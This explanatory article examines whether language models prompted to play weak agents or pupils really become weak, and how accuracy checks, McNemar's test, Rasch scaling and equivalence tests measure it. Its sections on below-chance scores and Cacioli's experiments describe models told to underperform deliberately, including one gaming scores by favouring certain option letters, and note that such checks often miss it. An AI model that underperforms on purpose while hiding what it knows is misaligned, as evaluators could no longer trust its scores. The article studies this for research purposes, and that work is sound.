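# Assigning roles to language models by instruction: can accuracy checks verify a deliberately weak agent?

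## What does it mean to assign a role to a language model by instruction?

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Given some text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Software draws one using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way, after further training that makes their output read like helpful replies. Because each prediction depends on the preceding text, anyone can try to change a model's behaviour by writing a few sentences above the conversation. Assigning a role by instruction means using those sentences to tell the model who it is, such as "you are a tax lawyer", "you are ten years old" or "you are a colleague who often gets things wrong". Researchers use this method to simulate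 experts, pupils and novices in experiments, and they often offer accuracy scores as evidence that the models adopted their roles.

Assigning a role is awkward when the role calls for less ability than the model has. For example, two agents running on the same strong model might answer four-option questions together. They see the same question, discuss it, and settle on one answer, but the experimenter has told one of them to be weak. It is then an open question whether that agent is actually weak.

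### What the instruction changes

A *system prompt* is the text that a developer puts before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes it as lasting for the whole conversation and outranking the user's messages. If it forbids copyrighted material and the user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi, the model should refuse. A *persona* is a description, usually in the system prompt, of a person or character that someone tells the model to be. An *agent* is one running copy of a model with its own instructions and message history. The *backbone model* is the trained model that produces the agent's answers, whatever the agent's role. The two agents above share a backbone model but have different instructions.

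People often fail to distinguish an agent from its backbone. Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, lists three things that academic papers call "ChatGPT": the default character that users meet on the website, everything that character runs on (including sampling settings and the web interface), and the bare model. This confusion is a serious problem in a study of weak agents, because "the model got half the questions right" could describe either the backbone or the agent with the weak role, and these are very different findings.

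Role instructions are common in deployed products. Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 public system prompts in July 2025 and used a language model to sort their contents into seven topics, one of which covers the AI's identity and role. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) cites that analysis in reporting that over 90% of the prompts contain role or identity instructions. That figure depends on the language model's sorting and on a skewed sample, since 1,107 of the prompts came from custom GPTs, which are chatbots that users set up for a single purpose. General-purpose products also use such instructions. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that the system prompts of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all had an identity cue within their first two lines, such as "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI."

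A language model is a conditional probability distribution $P_\theta(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$, where $w_1 \ldots w_n$ is the text so far and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted. Without a role, the agent draws its answer $a$ to a question $q$ from $P_\theta(a \mid q)$. Adding the role text $r$ changes this distribution to $P_\theta(a \mid r, q)$ but leaves $\theta$ unchanged. After the experimenter types "you are weak at biology", the weights still encode whatever they encoded about photosynthesis before.

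Sampedro Mazon and colleagues distinguish three places where a role can enter a language model: the input, the weights (through further training) and the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output. They found that a role prompt moved the activations only slightly in two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Activations under a role prompt pointed in nearly the same direction as activations under the default prompt (cosine similarity 0.98 to 0.99, where 1 means the same direction), and the difference between them was about a tenth as long as a typical activation. Even so, when the researchers removed the role prompt and added that difference directly to the activations, the share of Qwen's answers that a judge model scored as coherent and fully in role rose by up to 22.8 percentage points. The roles were occupations, such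 as lawyer and professor, so the study did not measure how far an instruction to be weak moves a model.

### A weak character on a strong model

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives the best-known account of how a model responds to an assigned role. The model's task is to predict text. When a prompt describes a participant in a dialogue and leaves that participant's next line blank, the most plausible continuation is what someone who fits the description would say, so the model produces that. On this view, the helpful assistant is also a character, and the model has no authentic voice underneath to return to.

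Shanahan and colleagues distinguish the characters from the simulator, which is the model together with its sampling procedure and interface. They write that the simulator's capacity is at least the sum of the capacities of all the characters it can produce. They do not discuss deliberately weak characters, but it follows that an expert-level model can play a novice whose ignorance appears in the text without limiting the simulator.

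Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a character in a story who states that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may share the mistake and be unable to write the line correctly. (They add a less likely possibility, that the number serves some other purpose, such as a coded message.) On every question that the backbone could have answered, an instructed weak agent has to err like the author who knows better. A small model that lacks the fact errs like the ignorant author and needs no instruction to do so. This is one form of *built-in weakness*, lower competence that comes from something other than instruction.

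The same issue arises in Shanahan and colleagues' classification of false statements. An agent can make things up, say something false "in good faith" when it plays an honest character and the weights hold wrong information, or play a deceiver. A strong model playing a sincere novice fits none of these well, because the character is honest but the weights hold the right answer. To tell their three cases apart, they propose regenerating the reply many times. Fabrications will vary widely, while good-faith errors will hardly vary. A deceiver's replies may hardly vary either, but asking the same question in a different context reveals the deception. A single wrong answer to a four-option question shows neither how much the replies vary nor how the agent answers in other contexts.

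Shanahan and colleagues' example of Twenty Questions matters even more for the weak agent. Someone tells a dialogue agent to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A person would pick an object and stick to it, but the agent never commits to one. It generates each answer to fit the earlier ones, so if the player has it regenerate the final reveal, it will sometimes name a different object. By the same reasoning, an agent instructed to be weak at biology has no list of biology facts that it lacks. It improvises its gaps as it answers, so it may miss a question about enzymes in one run and get it right in the next. Shanahan and colleagues note that the game is easy to repair by having the agent record its object in a hidden monologue. An experimenter could likewise make a weak agent write down what it does not know, a step that the instruction "you are weak" does not include.

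Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models, which have not yet been trained to be helpful, and they warn that such training may start to blur the distinction between simulator and character. Marks and colleagues argue that the distinction mostly still applies to current assistants. In their account, the network learns many characters during pretraining, and later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant, though they say they are unsure how complete this account is. Some evidence from inside the networks fits it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions in activation space for character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the finished model.

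But the Assistant partly persists when a model plays another character, so the played character is a mixture of its description and the model's own habits. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), four role-play personas kept a substantial core of the internal features that mark the default Assistant, which characters in ordinary stories lacked. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested for the same persistence in behaviour in *ANIMASK*. They had six models play characters in 40 stories and, at 3,846 decision points, compared the character's choice with the model's choice without the persona. In three-quarters of cases, the model's default choice was already one the persona would accept. In the rest, the model was more cautious than the character, holding back where the character should have pressed on.

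One of those habits is a problem for a weak agent, because developers train the Assistant to be correct. If some of the Assistant remains under the role, the agent will show *capability intrusion*, which is knowledge or skill that the role should lack. Neither study gave its characters a deficit in knowledge, so this is an untested prediction from their results.

### Why researchers hand out roles

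Developers assign roles to language models mostly because using real people is expensive. Test developers need to know how hard a question is before they use it, which takes trials with real pupils. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, describe the demand for simulated pupils who could stand in. Developers of assistants similarly need users for their assistants to practise on. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the dominant kind of simulated user in such training is a language model prompted to role-play one, sometimes with an added instruction about character, such as "Be Impatient".

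In one elaborate set-up, *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a simulated client seeks advice from the assistant under test. The client's model receives a persona card, a set of facts and a set of *unknowns*, and another model checks the simulation against the card and the facts. Each question runs under 12 conditions, from a neutral client to personas written just for that question, which makes 1,164 planned conversations per assistant. The unknowns are a modest version of the weak role, in which the designers specify what the character lacks and leave less for the model to improvise.

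Other researchers assign roles to divide labour, using software frameworks that give each agent an occupation and have the group work as an expert panel or a small firm. Researchers may also set up debates between a stronger and a weaker agent to test whether the better argument wins or only the more confident one, or give a team one error-prone member to test whether the others catch its errors or copy them. In these debates and teams, the gap in competence is the experimental treatment. A simulated customer who knows a little too much is a minor problem, but a debate can't test the effect of a competence gap if the supposedly weak agent is as good as its opponent.

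The instructions that assign a role can be very short. The baseline prompt in Balog and Bakken's study of Norwegian reading tests has three sentences, followed by the text and the question. The first sentence begins "You are simulating a 5th-grade student in Norway" and names the test. The second tells the model to read the text and answer as a typical pupil of ten or eleven would. The third is "The student may not always answer correctly."

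The prompt does not specify an error rate, and "may not always" could describe a pupil who gets 95% of questions right or one who gets 40%. It also does not specify which words or inferences a ten-year-old finds hard, or whether a pupil who misses one question about a passage is likely to miss the next. These details depend on how the model represents a fifth-grader and whether it acts on that representation.

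### Three claims that run together

In experimental psychology, a *manipulation check* measures whether a treatment changed what it was meant to change. For example, a researcher who shows people a sad film to study sadness asks them afterwards how sad they feel. For role-playing agents, the treatment is meant to change behaviour, and *role fidelity* is how closely an agent's behaviour matches its assigned role. *Construct validity* is a broader concept, which concerns whether a measure or treatment captures the concept it is named after. A treatment can pass a manipulation check and still lack construct validity. The sad film might bore people who then report feeling sad because they guess that the researcher wants that answer, so the film would pass the check without having made them sad.

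With the weak agent, a report can slide between three claims:

1. The prompt named a role. The system prompt contains the words "you are weak at this".
2. The agent scored as the role should. Over many questions, its share of correct answers came out where the experimenter wanted it.
3. The agent behaved as the role would. It found hard what a weak participant finds hard, reasoned as such a participant would, and kept this up with its partner.

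Reading the prompt settles the claim about naming, and it settles very little else. *R²A* (2026) has a formula that shows how much room there is between a named role and an enacted one:

$$\pi_\theta(\tau \mid x, p) = \int q_\theta(z \mid x, p)\; P_\theta(\tau \mid x, z)\, dz$$

Here $p$ is the persona text, $x$ the task and the conversation so far, $z$ the character state, and $\tau$ the resulting behaviour. The term $q_\theta$ describes *selection*, or which character the model adopts given the instruction, and $P_\theta$ describes *realization*, or how that character then acts. The formula describes what the model does and does not require the network to have two separate modules. An instruction to be weak can fail at either stage. The model may adopt the character of a helpful assistant who is being modest, or it may adopt that of a real novice but portray the novice badly, for example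 by pairing a child's vocabulary with graduate-level inferences.

An agent that announces its role is not necessarily playing it. In the experiments of Sampedro Mazon and colleagues, Llama named its role in 130 of 540 role-prompted answers, with phrases like "As a corporate M&A lawyer", while Qwen almost never did. Whether a role is visible in an answer also depends on the question. A judge model had to pick which of six roles had produced each of Qwen's role-prompted answers. It was correct for 94.4% of answers to questions from the role's own field, but only 26.4% of answers to questions from other fields. Guessing would be correct about one time in six.

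That drop does not prove failure, since a lawyer's remarks about gardening should sound much like anybody's. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses "persona" for a speaker's lasting characteristics rather than for a description in a prompt. It argues that a persona does not require identical behaviour everywhere, only a constant way of responding to the situation. The same person can write formally at work and casually to friends. The claim about behaviour is therefore about a pattern across situations. For the weak agent, these include easy and hard questions, answering alone and answering after the partner has spoken, and giving a letter and having to explain it.

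The score reduces that pattern to one number. Suppose the experimenter wants the weak agent to score 50%. If the agent really behaves like a participant who would get half of these questions right, it will score about 50% over enough questions. But a score of 50% doesn't show that the agent behaves this way, because an agent that works out every answer correctly and then substitutes a wrong letter half the time gets the same score. Its partner is then in discussion with an expert who sometimes misreports the answer.

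## How does an accuracy check work, and what can it detect?

An *accuracy check* is a manipulation check that compares an agent's share of correct answers with and without the role text. It can show whether the role text changed the agent's accuracy, and by how much. If the experimenter sets a target accuracy beforehand, the check can also show whether the agent's accuracy matches it, although this takes many more questions than detecting a drop. It shows very little about why the agent answered incorrectly, unless the agent scores below chance.

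### Running the check

The experimenter fixes a set of questions with known answers before looking at any results. The backbone model gets each question twice, in separate conversations, once with a neutral system prompt and once with the role prompt. Everything else stays the same, including the model version, the sampling settings, the order of the options and the rule for extracting the answer letter from the reply. The experimenter then marks the answers and compares the two results for each question.

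The rule for extracting an answer from a reply needs care because it can change the measured accuracy. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from a model's output on a set of school mathematics problems, and measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs. This was one model on one task, but a role could cause a similar problem because it changes how an agent talks. A filter may miss the answer of a novice who writes "um, maybe B, or is it C? I'll say B", and the resulting drop in accuracy would look like an effect of the role on competence.

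The neutral prompt provides the baseline. Without it, an experimenter who sees a score of 65% can't tell whether the backbone would have scored the same with no assigned role. Comparing a weak role with an expert role doesn't solve this, because either prompt could have caused the gap. *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025) tests models on mathematics problems with a high-performing persona, a low-performing persona and no persona. For most models, the high-performing persona scored within 5.6% of the no-persona baseline, so most of the gap between the two personas came from the low-performing one.

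A role prompt also differs from a bare prompt in tone, which might itself affect accuracy. Cacioli (2026) controlled for this in *Below-Chance Blindness*, in which three small models answered ten-option questions under several system prompts. One prompt told them to underperform deliberately. Another warned that the test was high-stakes and that errors would be closely scrutinized, but didn't ask for errors. Accuracy under the instruction to underperform averaged 6.2 points below the plain baseline and 6.1 points below the warning, so an alarming tone does not explain the drop.

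### A worked comparison

Suppose that an agent answers 200 four-option questions under both prompts, with these results:

| | Right under the role | Wrong under the role | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under the neutral prompt | 126 | 58 | 184 |
| Wrong under the neutral prompt | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

Accuracy falls from 92% to 65%. On 138 questions the result is the same under both prompts, so the whole drop comes from the other 62:

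$$\bar{d} = \frac{58 - 4}{200} = 0.27$$

A different 200 questions would have given a somewhat different drop. To estimate how different, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool and works with the difference on each question. Here the difference $d_i$ is 1 for the 58 questions that the agent got right only under the neutral prompt, −1 for the 4 that it got right only under the role, and 0 for the rest. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error in $\bar{d}$, is

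$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\sum_i (d_i - \bar{d})^2}{n-1}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{200}\cdot\frac{62 - 200 \times 0.27^2}{199}} \approx 0.0345$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 20 to 34 points. Treating the two scores as separate samples rather than paired ones would have given a standard error of 0.0388. Pairing reduces the standard error more when the same questions tend to be easy under both prompts. The reduction is modest here because the two sets of results correlate only weakly (about 0.25).

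McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, provides a significance test for the same table. If the role made no difference, each of the 62 questions with differing results would be equally likely to fall either way. The experimenter would expect 31 of them to be right only under the neutral prompt, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{62}/2 \approx 3.9$. The actual count of 58 is 6.9 standard deviations higher. Squaring that gives McNemar's statistic:

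$$\chi^2 = \frac{(58-4)^2}{58+4} \approx 47$$

If the role prompt had no effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value of 47 leaves no serious doubt that the prompt lowered the score. With enough questions, the test can also detect very small effects. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses an exact one-sided version to detect an accuracy loss of 0.79% in a model its developers had modified to run more cheaply.

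The full table matters even when the totals barely change. Singh went through 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals, and in 145 of them the two accuracies were identical. In 128 of those 145, the two models still got different questions right. The same can happen with roles. When Cacioli told Qwen-2.5-7B to underperform on law questions, its accuracy went from 30.0% to 30.6%. An experimenter who reported only those totals would conclude that the instruction did nothing, but the model got wrong 12% of the questions it had previously got right.

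### How much of the difference is noise?

The model samples its answers, so luck probably explains the 4 questions that the agent got right only under the weak role. Luck may also explain some of the 58.

The simplest way to find out is to run the neutral prompt twice and compare the answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test. Kaplan measured how often models gave safe answers to questions about self-interest, rather than accuracy, but the same procedure works for accuracy. Each of 40 model configurations answered every question in two independent rounds, and the two rounds typically differed by about 3 points although nothing had changed. If two runs of the neutral prompt in the worked example gave different answers to, say, 8 of the 200 questions, the experimenter would know roughly how many of the 62 switches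 to attribute to sampling.

Kaplan also reports that the smallest change a test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. With the standard error above, this is about 10 points. A check of this size would usually miss a role that lowered accuracy by 5 points, so "no significant drop" would be weak evidence that the model had ignored the role.

Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces the noise from random variation in the model's answers. Miller works through an example with 198 questions, almost as many as this test has, and plausible assumptions about how much answers vary. In that example, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. More repeats soon stop helping because they don't reduce the error that comes from which questions happen to be on the test.

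Miller advises against setting the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to zero as a way to avoid the repeats. Doing so changes the model's behaviour and can even increase the variance of the score. It is an especially bad idea for an instructed weak agent, because the agent generates its gaps as it answers. The experimenter would see only one set of gaps at temperature zero, and the agent's partner will encounter others if the experiment runs at a normal temperature.

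An agent that misreads a passage may miss every question about it, so ten questions on one passage provide less evidence than ten unrelated questions. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark. If the same ratio held for the 200 questions above, the interval around the 27-point drop would run from about 6 to 48 points. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends these corrections to more than two models on the same questions. Its methods would also suit an experiment with several roles.

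### Putting scores on a common scale

A drop of 27 points is hard to interpret without knowing the test. One reason is that agents can score by guessing. Suppose that an agent knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses evenly among the four options on the rest. Its accuracy $p$ will then be $k + (1-k)/4$, which rearranges to

$$k = \frac{p - 0.25}{0.75}$$

This standard correction for guessing turns 92% into 89% and 65% into 53%, so the drop grows from 27 points to 36. An agent at *chance level*, the accuracy expected from random guessing, gets a corrected score of zero. The correction makes four-option and ten-option tests easier to compare, but it assumes that the agent guesses when it doesn't know the answer. If the agent knows the answer and picks a wrong one on purpose, this assumption fails and the 53% doesn't estimate what the agent knows.

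The correction also ignores *item difficulty*, how often a reference population answers a question correctly. The Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, brings it in by giving each test-taker an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b$ on the same scale:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{e^{\theta - b}}{1 + e^{\theta - b}}$$

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. If a share $s$ of the reference population gets a question right, its difficulty is approximately $\log((1-s)/s)$. A question that half of the population gets right has difficulty 0, and one that only 20% get right has difficulty 1.4. Once the difficulties are known, an experimenter can estimate an agent's ability from which questions it answers correctly. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar,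 2025) used this method to place language models on the same scale as American pupils.

The advantage over raw accuracy shows up when the test changes. Suppose that all 200 questions in the worked example had difficulty 0. The agent's ability would be 2.44 under the neutral prompt and 0.62 under the role. Here is what the same two abilities would produce on easier and harder tests:

| Difficulty of every question | Neutral prompt | Weak role | Drop |
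|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 (easy) | 98% | 89% | 9 points |
| 0 | 92% | 65% | 27 points |
| 1.5 (hard) | 72% | 29% | 43 points |

The role lowers the agent's ability by the same amount in every row, but an experimenter who looked only at accuracy would think it had worked poorly on the easy test and very well on the hard one. This is a practical problem because researchers may check a role on one set of questions and then run the debate or teamwork on another.

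The easy test illustrates a ceiling effect. When even a weak participant would get most questions right, accuracy hardly falls however well the agent plays its role. This problem is common with strong backbones. A floor effect occurs when the backbone itself scores near chance. If it scores 30% on four-option questions, where guessing yields 25%, a role can lower the score through ignorance by only about 5 points, so agents with quite different degrees of weakness will all score near 25%.

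The Rasch model does not account for guessing. Its probability of a correct answer can fall toward zero, but someone guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, so the 29% in the last row is probably too low for a real multiple-choice test. For comparison, Srivatsa and colleagues include a baseline that picks answers at random, and it reached the 6th percentile of pupils on fourth-grade mathematics. The model also assumes that questions that are hard for the reference population are hard for the agent. This assumption can fail even when the total score looks right, because the agent may get different questions wrong.

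### Lower than baseline, or at the intended level?

McNemar's test compares the role's accuracy with the neutral prompt's, not with the level the experimenter wanted. If the plan was for a weak agent that gets half the questions right, an agent that gets 65% right misses that target, even with a test statistic of 47.

Models can also become weaker than intended. Srivatsa and colleagues told several models to answer like an average fourth-grader, and one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from the 98th percentile in reading to the 5th, when the target was the 50th. A check that only requires accuracy below baseline would count this as a clear success.

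The experimenter needs to state a target range before seeing the scores. Otherwise, an agent at 65% can be called "moderately weak" and one at 35% "very weak", and almost any drop can pass as the intended one. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and found none for which a threshold for equivalence had been declared in advance.

Researchers use an *equivalence test* to check whether an agent's true accuracy lies within a range. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual procedure, known as two one-sided tests. Ordinary significance tests can reject the hypothesis of no difference but can't support it, and a small study may find no difference simply because it is small. The equivalence test instead starts from the assumption that the true accuracy lies outside the range. For a target range of 45% to 55%, the experimenter has to reject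 both the hypothesis that it is 45% or lower and the hypothesis that it is 55% or higher. With the usual 5% threshold, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval around the score falls inside the range.

For the agent with 130 right out of 200, the 90% interval runs from 59% to 71%, entirely above the range. An agent with exactly 100 right wouldn't pass either. Its interval would be 44% to 56%, which sticks out at both ends, so the result would be undetermined. By Lakens's approximation, an agent whose true accuracy is exactly 50% needs about 860 questions to have an 80% chance of passing. A check with 200 questions is more than enough to show that a role did something, and not nearly enough to show that it produced 50% to within 5 points. (If the main experiment will use these same 200 questions and no others, the luck of which questions are in the test stops mattering, and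 repeated runs can do much of the work.)

A difference in accuracy can also be detectable yet small enough to pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark, compares models' accuracy in English and Korean. McNemar's test found a difference between the languages for four models, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, and all four models passed an equivalence test with a 10-point margin.

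Experimenters have to judge how close is close enough, and the margin should depend on the experiment. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) sets a margin of 5 points because the gap between its better and worse groups of models was 30 to 48 points, and repeats the test with margins of 3 and 7. Someone staging a debate between an agent at 92% and one at 50% could similarly argue that 5 points either side is small next to a gap of 42. Srivatsa and colleagues are much more lenient. Their core range for a simulated pupil is one unit of ability either side of the average. They assume that pupils' abilities follow a standard normal distribution, so this range runs from the 16th to the 84th percentile, and a model that outperforms four-fifths of the class could still pass as an average pupil. (The percentiles printed beside this range in the paper are for a wider band.)

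### Scores below chance

Suppose the weak agent gets only 30 of the 200 questions right. Guessing would give 50 on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 6.1$, so 30 is about 3.3 standard deviations below average. A guesser would score this low less than once in a thousand attempts. An agent that doesn't know the right answers has no way of avoiding them so reliably, so this agent probably recognises them and deliberately chooses others.

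Neuropsychologists use this reasoning to catch people who fake an impairment. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) describes tests in which the examinee must choose between a correct and an incorrect option. People with a genuine loss of memory or sensation score around 50%, while people who are pretending tend to avoid the correct option and score lower. *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes the forensic examination of a theft suspect who was feigning an intellectual disability. Asked which of two small sets of coins was worth more, he chose wrongly more than ten times in a row, whereas guessing produces ten straight errors about 0.1% of the time.

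The test needs enough questions for a score to fall clearly below chance. With ten four-option questions, a guesser gets every one wrong 5.6% of the time, so even a score of zero would be weak evidence against guessing. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* recommends choosing the number of trials and options to give usable thresholds both above and below chance. With 200 four-option questions, scores from about 38 to 62 are compatible with guessing. The same paper notes that a score under the lower threshold can also come from a technical or procedural error. With a language model, a misaligned answer key would be an obvious error to check for.

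The bigger limitation is that many pretenders never score below chance. Orthey and colleagues report that a substantial proportion deliberately randomise their answers, and the test misses them. Clinicians therefore often use cut-offs far above chance. The Test of Memory Malingering has 50 two-option items, so guessing gives about 25 correct answers, but according to *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* an examiner should suspect faking at 45 or less. *Malingering assessment after severe traumatic brain injury in forensic psychology* uses a Chinese digit-memory test with 24 items and a cut-off of 18. These cut-offs rely on tasks that look hard but that people with real brain injuries can usually do. Unlike the argument from chance, they require knowledge of how genuinely impaired people score.

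Cacioli tested whether language models told to underperform can be detected by scores below chance, and mostly they could not. Three models answered questions in four subjects, where guessing would score 10% on average. When told to underperform deliberately, no model scored significantly below chance in any subject, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction. One model was able to avoid right answers when the instruction was different, scoring 2.4% in economics after Cacioli told it to pick the option least likely to be correct.

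The third model, Llama-3-8B, did score lower, but it did so by answering E or F 58% of the time, almost regardless of the question. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy rose by 33 points under the instruction to do badly. An experimenter who saw only the lower total might take it for a convincing novice. Shuffling the options would help to expose this pattern. Cacioli did not shuffle them and names this as the main weakness of that finding. The models were also small, and Cacioli suggests that larger ones may avoid right answers based on their content.

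The argument doesn't apply to most weak roles, because the experimenter wants a score well above chance. The agent with 130 right scored 13 standard deviations above chance, so we can't tell from its score whether it recognised the right answers to the 58 questions it lost under the role.

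## Do models told to be weak score lower?

Some models score much lower when told to be weak, and others hardly change. When researchers gave seven models the same description of a pupil who is bad at mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 74%, while o1's stayed at 99%. Some researchers conclude that models can play down their abilities to fit a role, and others that no prompt can hold a capable model below its own level. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the tasks and questions they used.

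### Simulated children

In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 play children aged one to six. They chose children because psychologists have documented in detail what children can do at each age, and the models' training data probably included these findings.

The children faced two false-belief tasks, which test whether a child understands that other people can believe something untrue. In one, Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard, and his mother moves it to a drawer while he is out playing. The parent then asks where Maxi will look. The correct answer is the cupboard, but a child who doesn't understand false beliefs says the drawer. Three-year-olds often fail, and most children succeed by four and a half. In the other task, a candy box turns out to hold pencils, and the child has to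 say what a twin sister will think is inside.

The researchers used three kinds of prompt. The plain one introduced the text as a transcript of a conversation between a parent and a child of a stated age. The second had the model first explain, as an expert in child development, how children come to understand other minds. The third opened with about 100 turns of recorded conversation with a child of the right age, without stating the age.

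Over 1,296 trials, accuracy generally rose with the simulated child's age, and so did the complexity of the replies. But GPT-4 was too accurate in some conditions. In the chocolate task, it was usually right even when simulating a one-year-old. The paper is inconsistent about which prompt worked best. Its abstract singles out the real transcripts as a case where GPT-4 was too accurate, but its discussion calls them the most effective way to simulate a particular age.

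In two of the printed replies, the model adopts a young child's style of speech but fails to give a young child's answer. In one, a simulated one-year-old answers "Cup-cup! Choco!" Milička and colleagues rightly present this as a close imitation of how toddlers repeat syllables, but "cup-cup" means the cupboard, which is the right answer. In the other, a simulated two-year-old says "Cupboard!" and the model adds a note to justify the answer. In the note, the model correctly states that a two-year-old may not yet understand that other people have different beliefs, but concludes that such a child would name the cupboard, when a child without that understanding would name the drawer.

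The accuracy figures leave out replies such as "I don't know!" and replies that name a third location. GPT-4 rarely gave such replies except when playing a one-year-old, so its high score at that age covers only the trials in which it named the cupboard or the drawer. The design also gives only 12 trials for each combination of model, age and task under the plain prompt. Six correct answers out of 12 would give a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 79%. The rise across ages is therefore better supported than the score at any one age.

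### Word problems and a bad pupil

The seven-model comparison comes from *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, which used 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems that strong models nearly always solve. The weak persona was unusually detailed. It described a middle-school pupil who makes careless errors, gives up quickly and counts on fingers, and it told the model to make realistic mistakes. In a further condition, the researchers asked the model to check whether its answer fitted the persona and then revise it. Each figure averages three runs:

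| Model | No persona | Weak persona | Weak persona, then revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.0% | 46.3% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.6% | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.7% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 74.0% | 27.0% |
| o1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The researchers conclude that all of these models struggle to follow such instructions, and they write in their introduction that the drop was less than 5% for most models before revision. Their figures show a drop that small for only three of the seven models. The other four lost between 12 and 29 points.

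Claude initially solved nearly every problem, and its accuracy fell to 27% only after a second request. Showing the models an example of a weak pupil's answer lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy further, to 68.6%, but brought Claude's back up to 93.3%.

The instruction did change o1's manner. GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated the contrast between o1's strong and weak pupils at 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 3, even though both pupils got 99% of the problems right. Someone who read a few of the weak pupil's answers without checking whether they were correct might well think the role had worked.

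### The average American pupil

Srivatsa and colleagues asked for an average pupil rather than a bad one. For a model that outperforms almost every child, this is still an instruction to do much worse. They used 489 multiple-choice questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US government test for grades 4, 8 and 12. Of these, 249 were on mathematics and 240 on reading. Eleven models answered them with no role and with three forms of grade instruction:

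- The shortest told the model to act as an average student in the grade.
- A longer one also asked it to consider what such a student would choose, and why.
- The longest had it first judge whether the student would get the question right. If not, the model had to pick the most plausible wrong answer.

The researchers used the Rasch model to turn the results into percentiles among real pupils, so an average pupil is at 50. Here are six of the models, without and then with a grade instruction:

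| Model | Maths, grade 4 | Maths, grade 8 | Maths, grade 12 | Reading, grade 4 | Reading, grade 8 | Reading, grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 98.9 → 98.3 | 98.5 → 99.5 | 95.1 → 99.3 | 99.3 → 99.9 | 99.1 → 98.2 | 86.7 → 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.6 → 97.6 | 98.9 → 98.0 | 96.1 → 97.0 | 99.9 → 99.9 | 96.7 → 92.7 | 83.9 → 80.9 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 99.8 → 75.3 | 99.7 → 93.6 | 98.9 → 98.4 | 99.9 → 24.5 | 94.9 → 53.3 | 65.1 → 58.7 |
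| GPT-3.5-turbo | 89.0 → 44.7 | 70.8 → 11.7 | 79.5 → 45.5 | 99.7 → 61.8 | 98.2 → 65.9 | 68.3 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6 → 18.5 | 99.3 → 22.5 | 96.1 → 30.3 | 98.2 → 5.2 | 98.2 → 7.8 | 77.9 → 30.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.7 → 58.9 | 43.5 → 49.0 | 63.7 → 57.8 | 94.3 → 67.9 | 84.8 → 69.1 | 83.9 → 55.5 |

No pairing of model and prompt matched the average pupil in every grade and subject. GPT-3.5-turbo came fairly close in grades 4 and 12 but fell to the 12th percentile in grade 8 mathematics. LearnLM, which Google tuned for teaching, dropped to the 25th percentile in fourth-grade reading but stayed at the 98th in twelfth-grade mathematics. An experimenter who checked the role on only one of those two tests would badly misjudge LearnLM's performance on the other.

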